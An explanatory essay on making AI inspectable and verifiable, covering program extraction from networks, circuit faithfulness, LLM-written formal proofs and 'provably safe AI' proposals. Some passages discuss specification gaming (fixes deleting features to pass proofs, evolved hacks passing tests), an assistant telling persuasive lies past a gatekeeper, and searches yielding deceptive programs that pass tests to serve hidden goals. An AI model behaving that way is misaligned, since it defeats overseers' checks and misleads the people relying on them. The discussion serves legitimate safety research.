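Most recent successes of program synthesis on ARC depend on a neural network to write the programs. Systems that are entirely programs, with no neural network, are much rarer. Case and Danger built one called AlexNot in 2026 (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It uses evolutionary search to find the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, and hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search.

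AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and about $0.000035 per puzzle. That is close to the 12.64% that the third-best entry in the 2025 contest scored on the hidden puzzles, but far below 95.8%. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger say that AlexNot's reasoning is entirely human-readable, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

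The ARC systems therefore leave an inspector with quite different things to read:

| System | What does the searching | What produces the answer | What a person can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNot | Symbolic code | A symbolic program | The search and the program |
| Greenblatt's and Pang's | A language model, with tests | A Python program | The program |
| Berman's in 2025 | A language model, with tests | A language model following instructions | The instructions |
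| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | The model's own reasoning | The model | Whatever notes or reasoning it shows |

Networks that write programs can be very capable. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had language models write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as an executable program. The model checks the program against what has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with this method.

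Some of that gain has other causes. Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. The standard setup also seems to have lowered Sol's score, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large improvement just from preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history. Even so, a rise from 13% to 95% is hard to explain unless the programs caused much of it.

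GPT-6 Astra wrote similar programs when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote `maze_solver.py`, then added `combat_solver.py` for fights and `patrol_solver.py` for guards that move. Another file, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with what happened in the game. A programmer could read and test these files, which no one can do with the weights that produced them. But the files apply to a single game, and the network controls when they are used or rewritten.

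Auditing code is therefore more useful when the code stays the same. Google keeps one scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve and runs it without consulting the language model that wrote it, so people can check the rule once and know what will run. If a system writes a new program for every task, people have to check each program or trust the system. Software could check the programs quickly if someone supplied a specification. But the only specification for an ARC puzzle is a handful of examples, and `tallest_shape` may fit those as well as `largest_shape`.

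## Turning trained networks into programs

Another way to get a program is to train a network on the task with gradient descent, which scales better than symbolic search, and then translate the network into code. VIPER builds a decision tree that copies the network's behaviour. Other methods use the network's internals, and they can only work if the weights hold an orderly procedure. The hypothesis that deep learning is a search for programs would suggest that the weights do.

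### An algorithm recovered by hand

The standard example is a small *transformer* (the type of network used in language models) that learned addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round at 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds.

The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the sine and cosine of this angle and combines those of a and b using rules such as

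cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This gives it the sine and cosine for a + b without ever computing the sum itself. It then gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

using a handful of frequencies, and picks the c with the highest score.

With a = 100, b = 30 and the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, c = 17 makes a + b − c equal 113, so each angle is a whole number of turns, each cosine is 1, and the score is 5. For c = 18, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97. Because 113 is prime, none of the cosines can equal 1 for a wrong answer, so the right answer always scores highest. A single frequency would also work in principle, but with k = 1 the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a little noise could reverse their order.

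Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing the key frequencies from the network, which reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing the other frequencies did not lower it. A computer can verify the network without the formula by trying all 12,769 pairs of inputs. The formula explains why the answers are right, but finding it took a lot of skilled work on one tiny network.

### From a small network to Python

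*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of work with a system called MIPS. It uses *recurrent networks*, which process a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers in memory between steps. Such a network is a circuit run in a loop, so it is already structured like a simple program.

MIPS first trains networks of different sizes until it finds a small one that gets every test answer right. Many sets of weights give the same behaviour. For example, a network can store 99 − x instead of x and undo the change later. So MIPS converts the weights to a standard form and rounds any within 0.01 of a whole number.

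Next, MIPS records the network's memory as it runs. When the task was to add two binary numbers, 10,000 states fell into four tight clusters, which suggests the memory holds two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This doesn't scale far, since three bits allow 40,320 labellings and four allow about 21 trillion. For whole numbers, MIPS looks for even spacing instead. States at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they could stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

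The network is now a table that gives the next state for each state and input. In the last step, MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. For binary addition, it produced a short Python program that amounts to this:

```
carry = 0
for each of the ten pairs of bits (c, d):
    output carry XOR c XOR d
    carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, else 0
```

This is the method children learn at school. The Python version calls the carry b, so a reader has to work out what it stands for. The lowest digit comes first, so 3 + 1 starts with the bits 1 and 1, which give 0 and carry 1. The next bits, 1 and 0, plus the carry again give 0 and carry 1. The third step gives 1, so the output is 0, 0, 1, which is 4.

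MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. MIPS's total included 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve. We can infer little about current models from this comparison, because it dates from January 2024 and GPT-4 Turbo saw only two example lists in each of its three attempts. Michaud and colleagues also left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 32 successes measure how well MIPS translates trained networks into code, not how often the whole process from examples to code works.

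Some failures came close to succeeding. For the difference between two absolute values, the extracted table had a few wrong entries, so no formula fitted it, although a person could have guessed the right one. To find the most common number in a list, other networks kept a continuous quantity in memory instead of discrete states, and MIPS can't convert that. MIPS extracted a program for addition modulo 3 but not for modulo 4 to 8, and it failed on ordinary addition in every base from 3 to 7.

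The successful programs are short but sometimes odd. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number, and outputs 884 minus what is left. The one for AND keeps two bits of memory that it doesn't need and updates one of them with a six-part formula, although `c and d` would be enough. Two of the six parts apply only when the inputs differ, and in that case the other bit makes the output 0 anyway. So these two parts are neutral code, which MIPS produced without evolution.

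### Networks built to convert

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict the network before training so that it can be converted exactly into a program. At each position in the text, a Transformer Program stores information in a fixed set of named variables, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes it together in a long list of numbers. Its *attention heads*, the parts that move information between positions, each follow a simple matching rule, such as "from position 5, look at position 4". A head either copies a value from the matching position or counts the matches. The other layers are lookup tables with two inputs.

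Each of these parts corresponds to a short Python function. Gradient descent can't choose directly between separate rules, so the network blends many rules during training. The training procedure gradually narrows each blend to a single rule, and a converter then writes out the code.

Friedman and colleagues tested this on seven small tasks, mostly with at most eight symbols of input. Five of the programs got more than 99% of output symbols right. These are some of the results:

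| Task | Symbols correct | Lines of Python | Lines after simplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |

A person can reverse a list in one line of Python, or in about three lines using only the operations a transformer allows.

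Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines. One of its heads checks for a 1 when filling the first places in the output and for a 4 when filling later ones. If the number is present, the head raises that number's score for that place. Many such rules of thumb contribute to the scores, and the program outputs the symbol with the highest total. A reader can follow any one rule, but whether the program sorts correctly depends on how the weights of all the rules add up.

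The method also worked on news text, where a Transformer Program scored 76.1 on a standard measure of finding the names of people, places and organisations, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. The program is more likely to label a word as a place if the previous word belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In", which makes sense, but also "Saturday" and "match". On harder versions of the small tasks, with up to 16 symbols, ordinary transformers did better, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst case.

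### The program that couldn't say seven

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained these networks again in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and counted an answer as right only if every symbol was right. When ranking by frequency, the networks got 82.89% of symbols right but only 16.45% of whole answers. For addition, they got 75.12% of symbols and 2.73% of whole answers right.

The program that counts occurrences got every answer right on its test set, but a verification tool built on the solver Z3 found that it answers 6 when given seven copies of the number 4. Reading the code showed that the program counts all seven copies but then chooses its answer from a list of labels that stops at six, because no training example had seven as its answer.

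Lee and colleagues tested another network of the same design on all 335,922 permitted inputs. It was wrong on 42, about one in 8,000, each of which contained a number that appeared six or seven times. They added examples with large counts to the training data and trained five new networks, all of which were right on every input. Verification with the solver had found the error, and inspection of the code had shown its cause.

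Reading was less useful for the program that ranks symbols by frequency, which has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should return 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong second symbol to one component. Without it, the correct symbol, 3, would have scored 15.894 and 4 would have scored 15.797. The component correctly counts four 4s, but its learned weights then lower the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445. This explains one mistake precisely, but Lee and colleagues did not work out how the program ranks symbols in general.

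Z3 was also practical only for short inputs. On a related counting task, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs with a total length of seven, and after eight hours it had not finished checking those with a total length of eight. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on every input of that length.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers trained in the usual way. The first step of its method translates the whole network into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. The translation is exact if a rescaling step inside the network can be replaced by a fixed linear operation, but the program has a line for practically every route that information can take through the layers. The program for a four-layer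 network that finds the most frequent letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines.

The second step removes whatever barely affects the output and, where possible, replaces tables of weights with named operations such as "same symbol" or "previous position". This left three lines, which in words are:

```
shares = average of the letters seen so far
scores = shares
answer = letter with the highest score
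```

On the string abbcb, the shares are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, so the answer is b. A one-layer network trained on the same task was also reduced to a three-line program.

Line counts can make these programs look simpler than they are, since a single line may refer to a large table. The sorting program relies on a table with a row and a column for every number. Huang and colleagues read it as a heat map, where the highest values favour the next number up. The table is still much easier to interpret than raw weights, because its rows and columns stand for known symbols.

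Huang and colleagues could decompile only networks that also handled inputs longer than any they had trained on. Training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and the longer test inputs had up to 150. Networks for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks passed the longer tests, and the researchers could decompile them. The researchers also trained networks to recognise 17 simple formal languages. Fourteen of these networks passed, and the researchers could decompile nine of the fourteen.

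This is good evidence that gradient descent sometimes finds a short program. But for each task, Huang and colleagues kept the network that performed best on long inputs, so we can't infer how often ordinary training finds one. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, though parts of one might.

### Language models with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make language models easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. The result is still a circuit rather than code, but a person can sometimes write down the procedure it follows.

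They tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task alone. On average, these parts were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The part that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The model then outputs the matching mark.

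Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that it would make errors on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among forty tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is inspection in the demanding sense, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error they had not yet seen.

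Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied closely. They only partly explained the most complicated behaviour, which was remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string. They could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. They conclude that this method can't produce readable versions of the most capable models.

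OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also acknowledges that large parts of the computation in even these small models remain unexplained. The four components that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the explanation uses only nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes some progress on the rest, reporting that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

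### Does the program match the network?

If people keep using the network, they need to know that the extracted program behaves the same way, including on inputs nobody tried. This equivalence is best supported for Transformer Programs, because the conversion is exact once every choice has become discrete. But training may produce the best network before then. In one addition run, Lee and colleagues found a network that got 90.50% of answers right while it was still blending rules, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right.

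MIPS replaces the network's slightly fuzzy states with exact ones and checks the program on test lists. For binary addition, Michaud and colleagues also translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with an automatic prover, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly, dropping any final carry. The proof does not cover the network the program came from.

Huang and colleagues compare each program with the network on random inputs of up to 150 symbols. They accept a program if its whole output matches the network's on at least 90% of the inputs, and they select the shortest accepted program. This method could easily select a short program that ignores a rare case, and that case might be what an auditor most wants to know about.

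Gao and colleagues test their circuits by intervening in the model. They fix every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the circuit still does its task. When they disable the circuit's own nodes instead, the model does the task badly. However, Drori (2026) showed in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the search for a small circuit can find a procedure the model doesn't use.

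Drori trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse ones usually have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". By switching off the right nodes, the search had in effect built a new program out of the model's parts.

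A second test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In all the examples used to find the circuit, one name was a man's and the other a woman's. Two rules fit these examples, as can happen in an ARC puzzle. A circuit could match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that were nearly always wrong on these sentences.

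Drori blames the method used to find circuits rather than sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, and thinks that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. Unfaithful circuits aren't confined to sparse models. *Cross-layer transcoders* are tools for tracing circuits in ordinary language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds that, in a toy model whose workings were known, these tools can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step rules that gives the same answers.

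If an extracted program does the whole job, people can discard the network and run the program instead, and it no longer matters whether the program is faithful to the network. Anyone who needs to add ten-bit numbers, for example, can use the proven adder. The 12-node circuit, however, can only close a string in Python, so anyone who wants the rest of the code written still has to run the full model.

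## Code that comes with a proof

The proof for the binary adder that MIPS extracted came last, after a network had learned the task and a search had turned the network into code. One can instead start with a specification and accept only programs that come with a proof that they meet it. The search method then hardly matters, because people have to trust the specification and the software that checks the proof, but not whoever or whatever wrote the code.

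### Propose, check, repeat

*On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4* (2015) specifies the larger of two numbers with three conditions:

```
f(x, y) ≥ x
f(x, y) ≥ y
f(x, y) = x  or  f(x, y) = y
```

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* finds a program for such a specification by alternating between two steps, as *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains. First, a search proposes a program that meets the specification on a few example inputs. Then an automatic solver looks for an input on which the program breaks the specification. If the solver finds one, that input joins the examples and the search tries again. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program is finished.

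Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the language has x, y, 0, 1, addition and if-then-else. The search tries shorter programs first, and variables before constants. It starts with the single example (0, 1):

| Round | Examples | Proposal | Solver's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 1) | y | Wrong on (1, 0), where it gives 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 | Wrong on (2, 0), where it gives 1 |
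| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0) | x + y | Wrong on (1, 1), where it gives 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) | if x ≥ y then x else y | No counterexample exists |

The proof in the last round has two cases. If x ≥ y, the program returns x, which is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. Otherwise it returns y, and the same argument works with x and y swapped.

The four examples alone would not have been enough. The program "if x ≥ y then x else 1" also gets all four right, but it wrongly gives 1 on (0, 2). A search that only fitted examples could have returned this program, while the solver would have rejected it.

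The method tries smaller programs first, so it tends to return the simplest one that works, according to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025). Simpler programs are also easier to read. However, the method can run forever if the language is too small to contain a working program. Without if-then-else, every program in our language is a linear formula, ax + by + c. Only x + y fits the first three examples, and it fails the fourth, so no program in the language works. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) automates this kind of argument and illustrates it with the same maximum problem.

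An older approach gets the program out of the proof itself. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, give the example of a function that checks whether a number n is at most as large as everything in a list. The proof goes by induction on the length of the list. For an empty list the answer is yes. For a longer one, n has to be at most as large as the first item, and the claim has to hold for the rest. Each step of the proof becomes a line of code:

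```
check(n, empty list)   = true
check(n, first + rest) = if n ≤ first then check(n, rest) else false
```

The proofs for large programs were far too long to find automatically, so people had to guide the process. Arnania and colleagues also say that writing a complete specification is often as hard as writing the code.

### Theorems that useless code satisfies

An incomplete specification can be worse than none, because a useless program can meet it and come with a valid proof. If the maximum example lacked its third condition and the inputs were numbers from 0 to 255, a program that always returned 255 would meet the specification. GenProg's sorting program that always output an empty list would also satisfy the theorem "the output is in order". A sorting specification has to require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

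In a real example from early 2026, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a language for writing programs, theorems and proofs. It then proved that if you compress any data smaller than 1 GiB at any compression level and decompress the result, you get the original data back. De Moura, the creator of Lean, shows this theorem on a slide.

A "compressor" and a "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem but save no space. The theorem also doesn't require that other software be able to read the compressed files. The Lean version passed the original library's test suite, which is good evidence that it compresses, but that evidence comes from testing rather than from the proof.

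*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a later test of the Lean version by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to the extract on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code. Fuzzing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on, so the program still had a security hole despite the proof.

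Cryptography is one of the few areas of software that already have good specifications, because standards bodies publish precise descriptions of the algorithms. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning such a standard into a formal specification, translating the program into a mathematical model, and proving that the model matches the specification.

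### Language models that write proofs

Language models can now write the code, the proof, or both. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit them especially well, because if a model makes up a step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine the model.

The benchmarks of 2025 showed models getting better at this from a low starting point. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of them, an adequate specification for 51.0% and a valid proof for 3.6%. To guard against weak specifications, *CLEVER* (Thakur and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. The model must then write code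 and prove that the code meets the specification. No model completed more than one of the 161 problems.

Models did much better when people supplied the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 specifications and asked models to write code and prove that it met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny's automatic prover fills in many steps that have to be written out in Lean, though the tasks also differed between languages.

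These scores went out of date quickly. By the end of 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle system could prove 96.8% of the VERINA tasks when given the code and the specification. In 2026 the work moved from exercises to real software. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for financial contracts. The proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

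### 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a far larger effort, in which Claude worked with Theorem, a verification start-up, to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each has short test programs that take an arbitrary file and pass it to the library's functions. The project turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error. (A memory-safety error means reading or writing memory that the program shouldn't touch, which attackers often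 exploit.)

The proof can cover files that the test never tries. Suppose a library crashes only when a file begins with eight particular bytes. Someone who tried a million random files every second for a year would have less than two chances in a million of hitting them. Real fuzzers do much better because they use the program's response to each file to choose later ones, but they can't try every possible file, since the number of files under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

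Claude could not prove false theorems, so the work also exposed bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody needs to read them, because the proof checker Rocq has checked every line.

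Such work is usually compared with the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The volume of proof produced has grown enormously since then, but the seL4 proof established much more about its program. It showed that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs establish only that a test program doesn't crash, which would be true even of an image library that returned a blank picture for every file.

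"Doesn't crash" is a reasonable specification here because the libraries already exist and people use them every day. It would be useless as the goal of a search, since a program that exits immediately never crashes. Fixes can introduce the same problem, because removing a feature from a library makes it easier to prove safe, much as GenProg's deletions made its tests easier to pass. A no-crash proof doesn't establish that the feature is still there, so someone has to check each fix by other means.

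Claude proved a stronger property in some cases. OpenNET reports a proof that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. This is a sensible way to check a specification, but it doesn't prove that the specification is correct.

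The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the RISC-V family of processors and the parts of Linux that the programs call. They don't cover programs with several threads, libraries that load while a program is running, or faulty hardware. Most people run versions compiled for other processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't automatically apply to those.

Verifying compiled code removes one large assumption, because the compiler can't introduce a bug afterwards. The original seL4 proof had to assume the compiler was correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind, and notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

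### What people still have to read

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind published proofs about the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people and an AI agent write the specification together. Other agents then work on the proofs by themselves, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the specification people approved.

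Users care about these properties. For example, *forward secrecy* means someone who steals your keys today can't read yesterday's messages, and *post-compromise security* means the conversation becomes safe again some time after a theft. These proofs connect the guarantees to the unmodified machine code, whereas earlier proofs about such protocols concerned designs on paper.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (The announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives the figure as over three million.) The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. So a human reviewer has to read one line for every 250 that the checker handles. That is a big improvement, but 26,000 lines is still three times the length of the seL4 kernel, and a mistake in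 them could mean the theorem doesn't prove what everyone thinks it does.

The proof doesn't cover the whole app either. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small program built around part of Signal's library. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels among the omissions. A side channel is a physical leak; for example, the time a calculation takes can reveal part of a key.

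Many projects called verified prove much less. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 write a Lean model of a software kit and reason about it, which led to 16 fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, are enthusiastic about this use. But a proof about such a model applies to the software only where the two match, and nobody had proved that they do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the field but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

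### Proving things about a network

These proofs are all about ordinary code. For neural networks, the most common theorem is *local robustness*, meaning that changing each pixel of a particular picture by up to a certain amount never changes the network's label.

Bollig's small network for the maximum of two numbers is enough to show the method. It computes

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

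If each number in the input (3, 2) changes by at most 0.1, then x1 − x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, x2 lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the last term is 0. Adding these bounds proves that the output lies between 2.7 and 3.3 for every input in that range, of which there are infinitely many.

The bounds are looser than necessary because they allow x2 to be high in one term of the sum and low in another. A better verifier keeps track of the formulas. It computes that x1 − x2 is always positive in this region, so the first neuron passes its input on and the output is (x1 − x2) + x2, which is x1. That gives the exact range, 2.9 to 3.1.

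This shortcut fails near (2, 2), because x1 − x2 can be positive or negative there. The verifier then has to check case by case again, and a large network may have thousands of neurons like this one. For a classifier, the verifier bounds the score of the correct label minus the score of each other label. If every difference stays above zero, no permitted change can alter the answer.

Teams compare their verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. One standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has only 300 ReLU neurons, yet in 2017 Reluplex took hours to answer some questions about them. The best tools now settle nearly all of the competition's 186 questions about these networks within its time limits. In 2025, eight teams took part, and α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with case splitting, won for the fifth year running.

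One of the largest networks in the competition has been VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. A question about a network that large can still be easy if only a few pixels may change. The competition's transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have had fewer than 100,000 weights, while leading language models have hundreds of billions or more.

The theorems are also narrower. A robustness proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover the next photograph, and it doesn't show that the label was right. Claude's proof for a library, by contrast, covers every file below the size limit. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, people can state rules about whole regions of inputs, like "if the other aircraft is far away, don't recommend a sharp turn", but nobody knows how to state such a rule in pixels.

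### Building safe AI out of proofs

A network that nobody can verify can still write programs that people can verify. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI produce code together with a proof that the code meets human requirements, and that hardware run only code with such a proof. If an AI system has learned something useful, other AI would extract it from the weights as a program and verify the program. MIPS, which Tegmark helped to develop, extracts programs from very small networks. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to AI that is guaranteed to be controllable.

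The plan is appealing because it doesn't require the AI doing the work to be honest or well understood. Even if the AI tries to deceive, a checker of a few thousand lines will reject a false proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea to a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system may contain a neural network, as long as a verified component checks the network's proposed actions before they take effect.

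Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took this up in its Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million and Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" of this kind and test it in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025 ARIA shifted its emphasis to general tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, because commercial AI was improving so fast. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is also working on ordinary software for now. Its 2026 slides set out the stages of Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal. The proponents have been right that AI would make proofs easy to produce, but the proofs so far cover messaging and compression software, not the behaviour of an advanced AI system.

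Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the plan can't deliver its guarantees where they matter most. A proof is about symbols, so applying it to the physical world requires a model of that world and accurate measurements of its present state. Neither is close to available for the threats people worry about, such as engineered diseases. Specifying the harm is no easier, because "Don't hurt anyone" would need a definition of hurting that covers slow poisons, bad advice and every other way a capable system might hurt someone.

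The proofs we have seen give some support for this. Even the proof for Signal, which deals only with messages and keys, leaves out side channels, because they depend on how a physical chip behaves. The proof for the toy Pong controller needed exact physics and an assumption about the ball's speed.

Proponents reply that a world model only has to set limits that reality stays within, not predict what will happen. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. It stops within 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres, whatever the state of the tyres. If a simple program brakes whenever an obstacle comes within 12 metres, and the remaining 2 metres cover the delay in reacting, one can prove that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle that its sensors report. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 1 metre per second every second,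 so it would need 50 metres to stop and the proof would no longer apply. A monitor can compare the measured braking with the assumed minimum and slow the robot down when the assumption looks doubtful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also stress that a specification can be written for a particular task. For example, it can require that the voltage in a power grid stay within limits without defining harm in general. AI can help write the models, with people reviewing the result.

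This is a good reply for robots, power grids and other machines with a few measurable dangers, and engineers have long worked in a similar way. It doesn't help much with a general-purpose assistant, which acts mainly by giving people text. The text's effects depend on what people believe and decide after reading it, and a limit broad enough to cover every possible reader would rule out either almost nothing or almost everything. A gatekeeper could still usefully restrict which files and machines the assistant can reach, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from telling persuasive lies.

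## Does the search itself favour deceptive solutions?

None of the evolved hacks described so far came from a program with a goal of its own. The cache policies that evicted nothing, for example, failed because their code was missing five characters. Some AI safety researchers worry that a search could also find a program that does have a goal and passes its tests only because passing serves that goal. In theory, this might be more likely when searching over programs than over circuits, which would be a strong argument against searching over programs.

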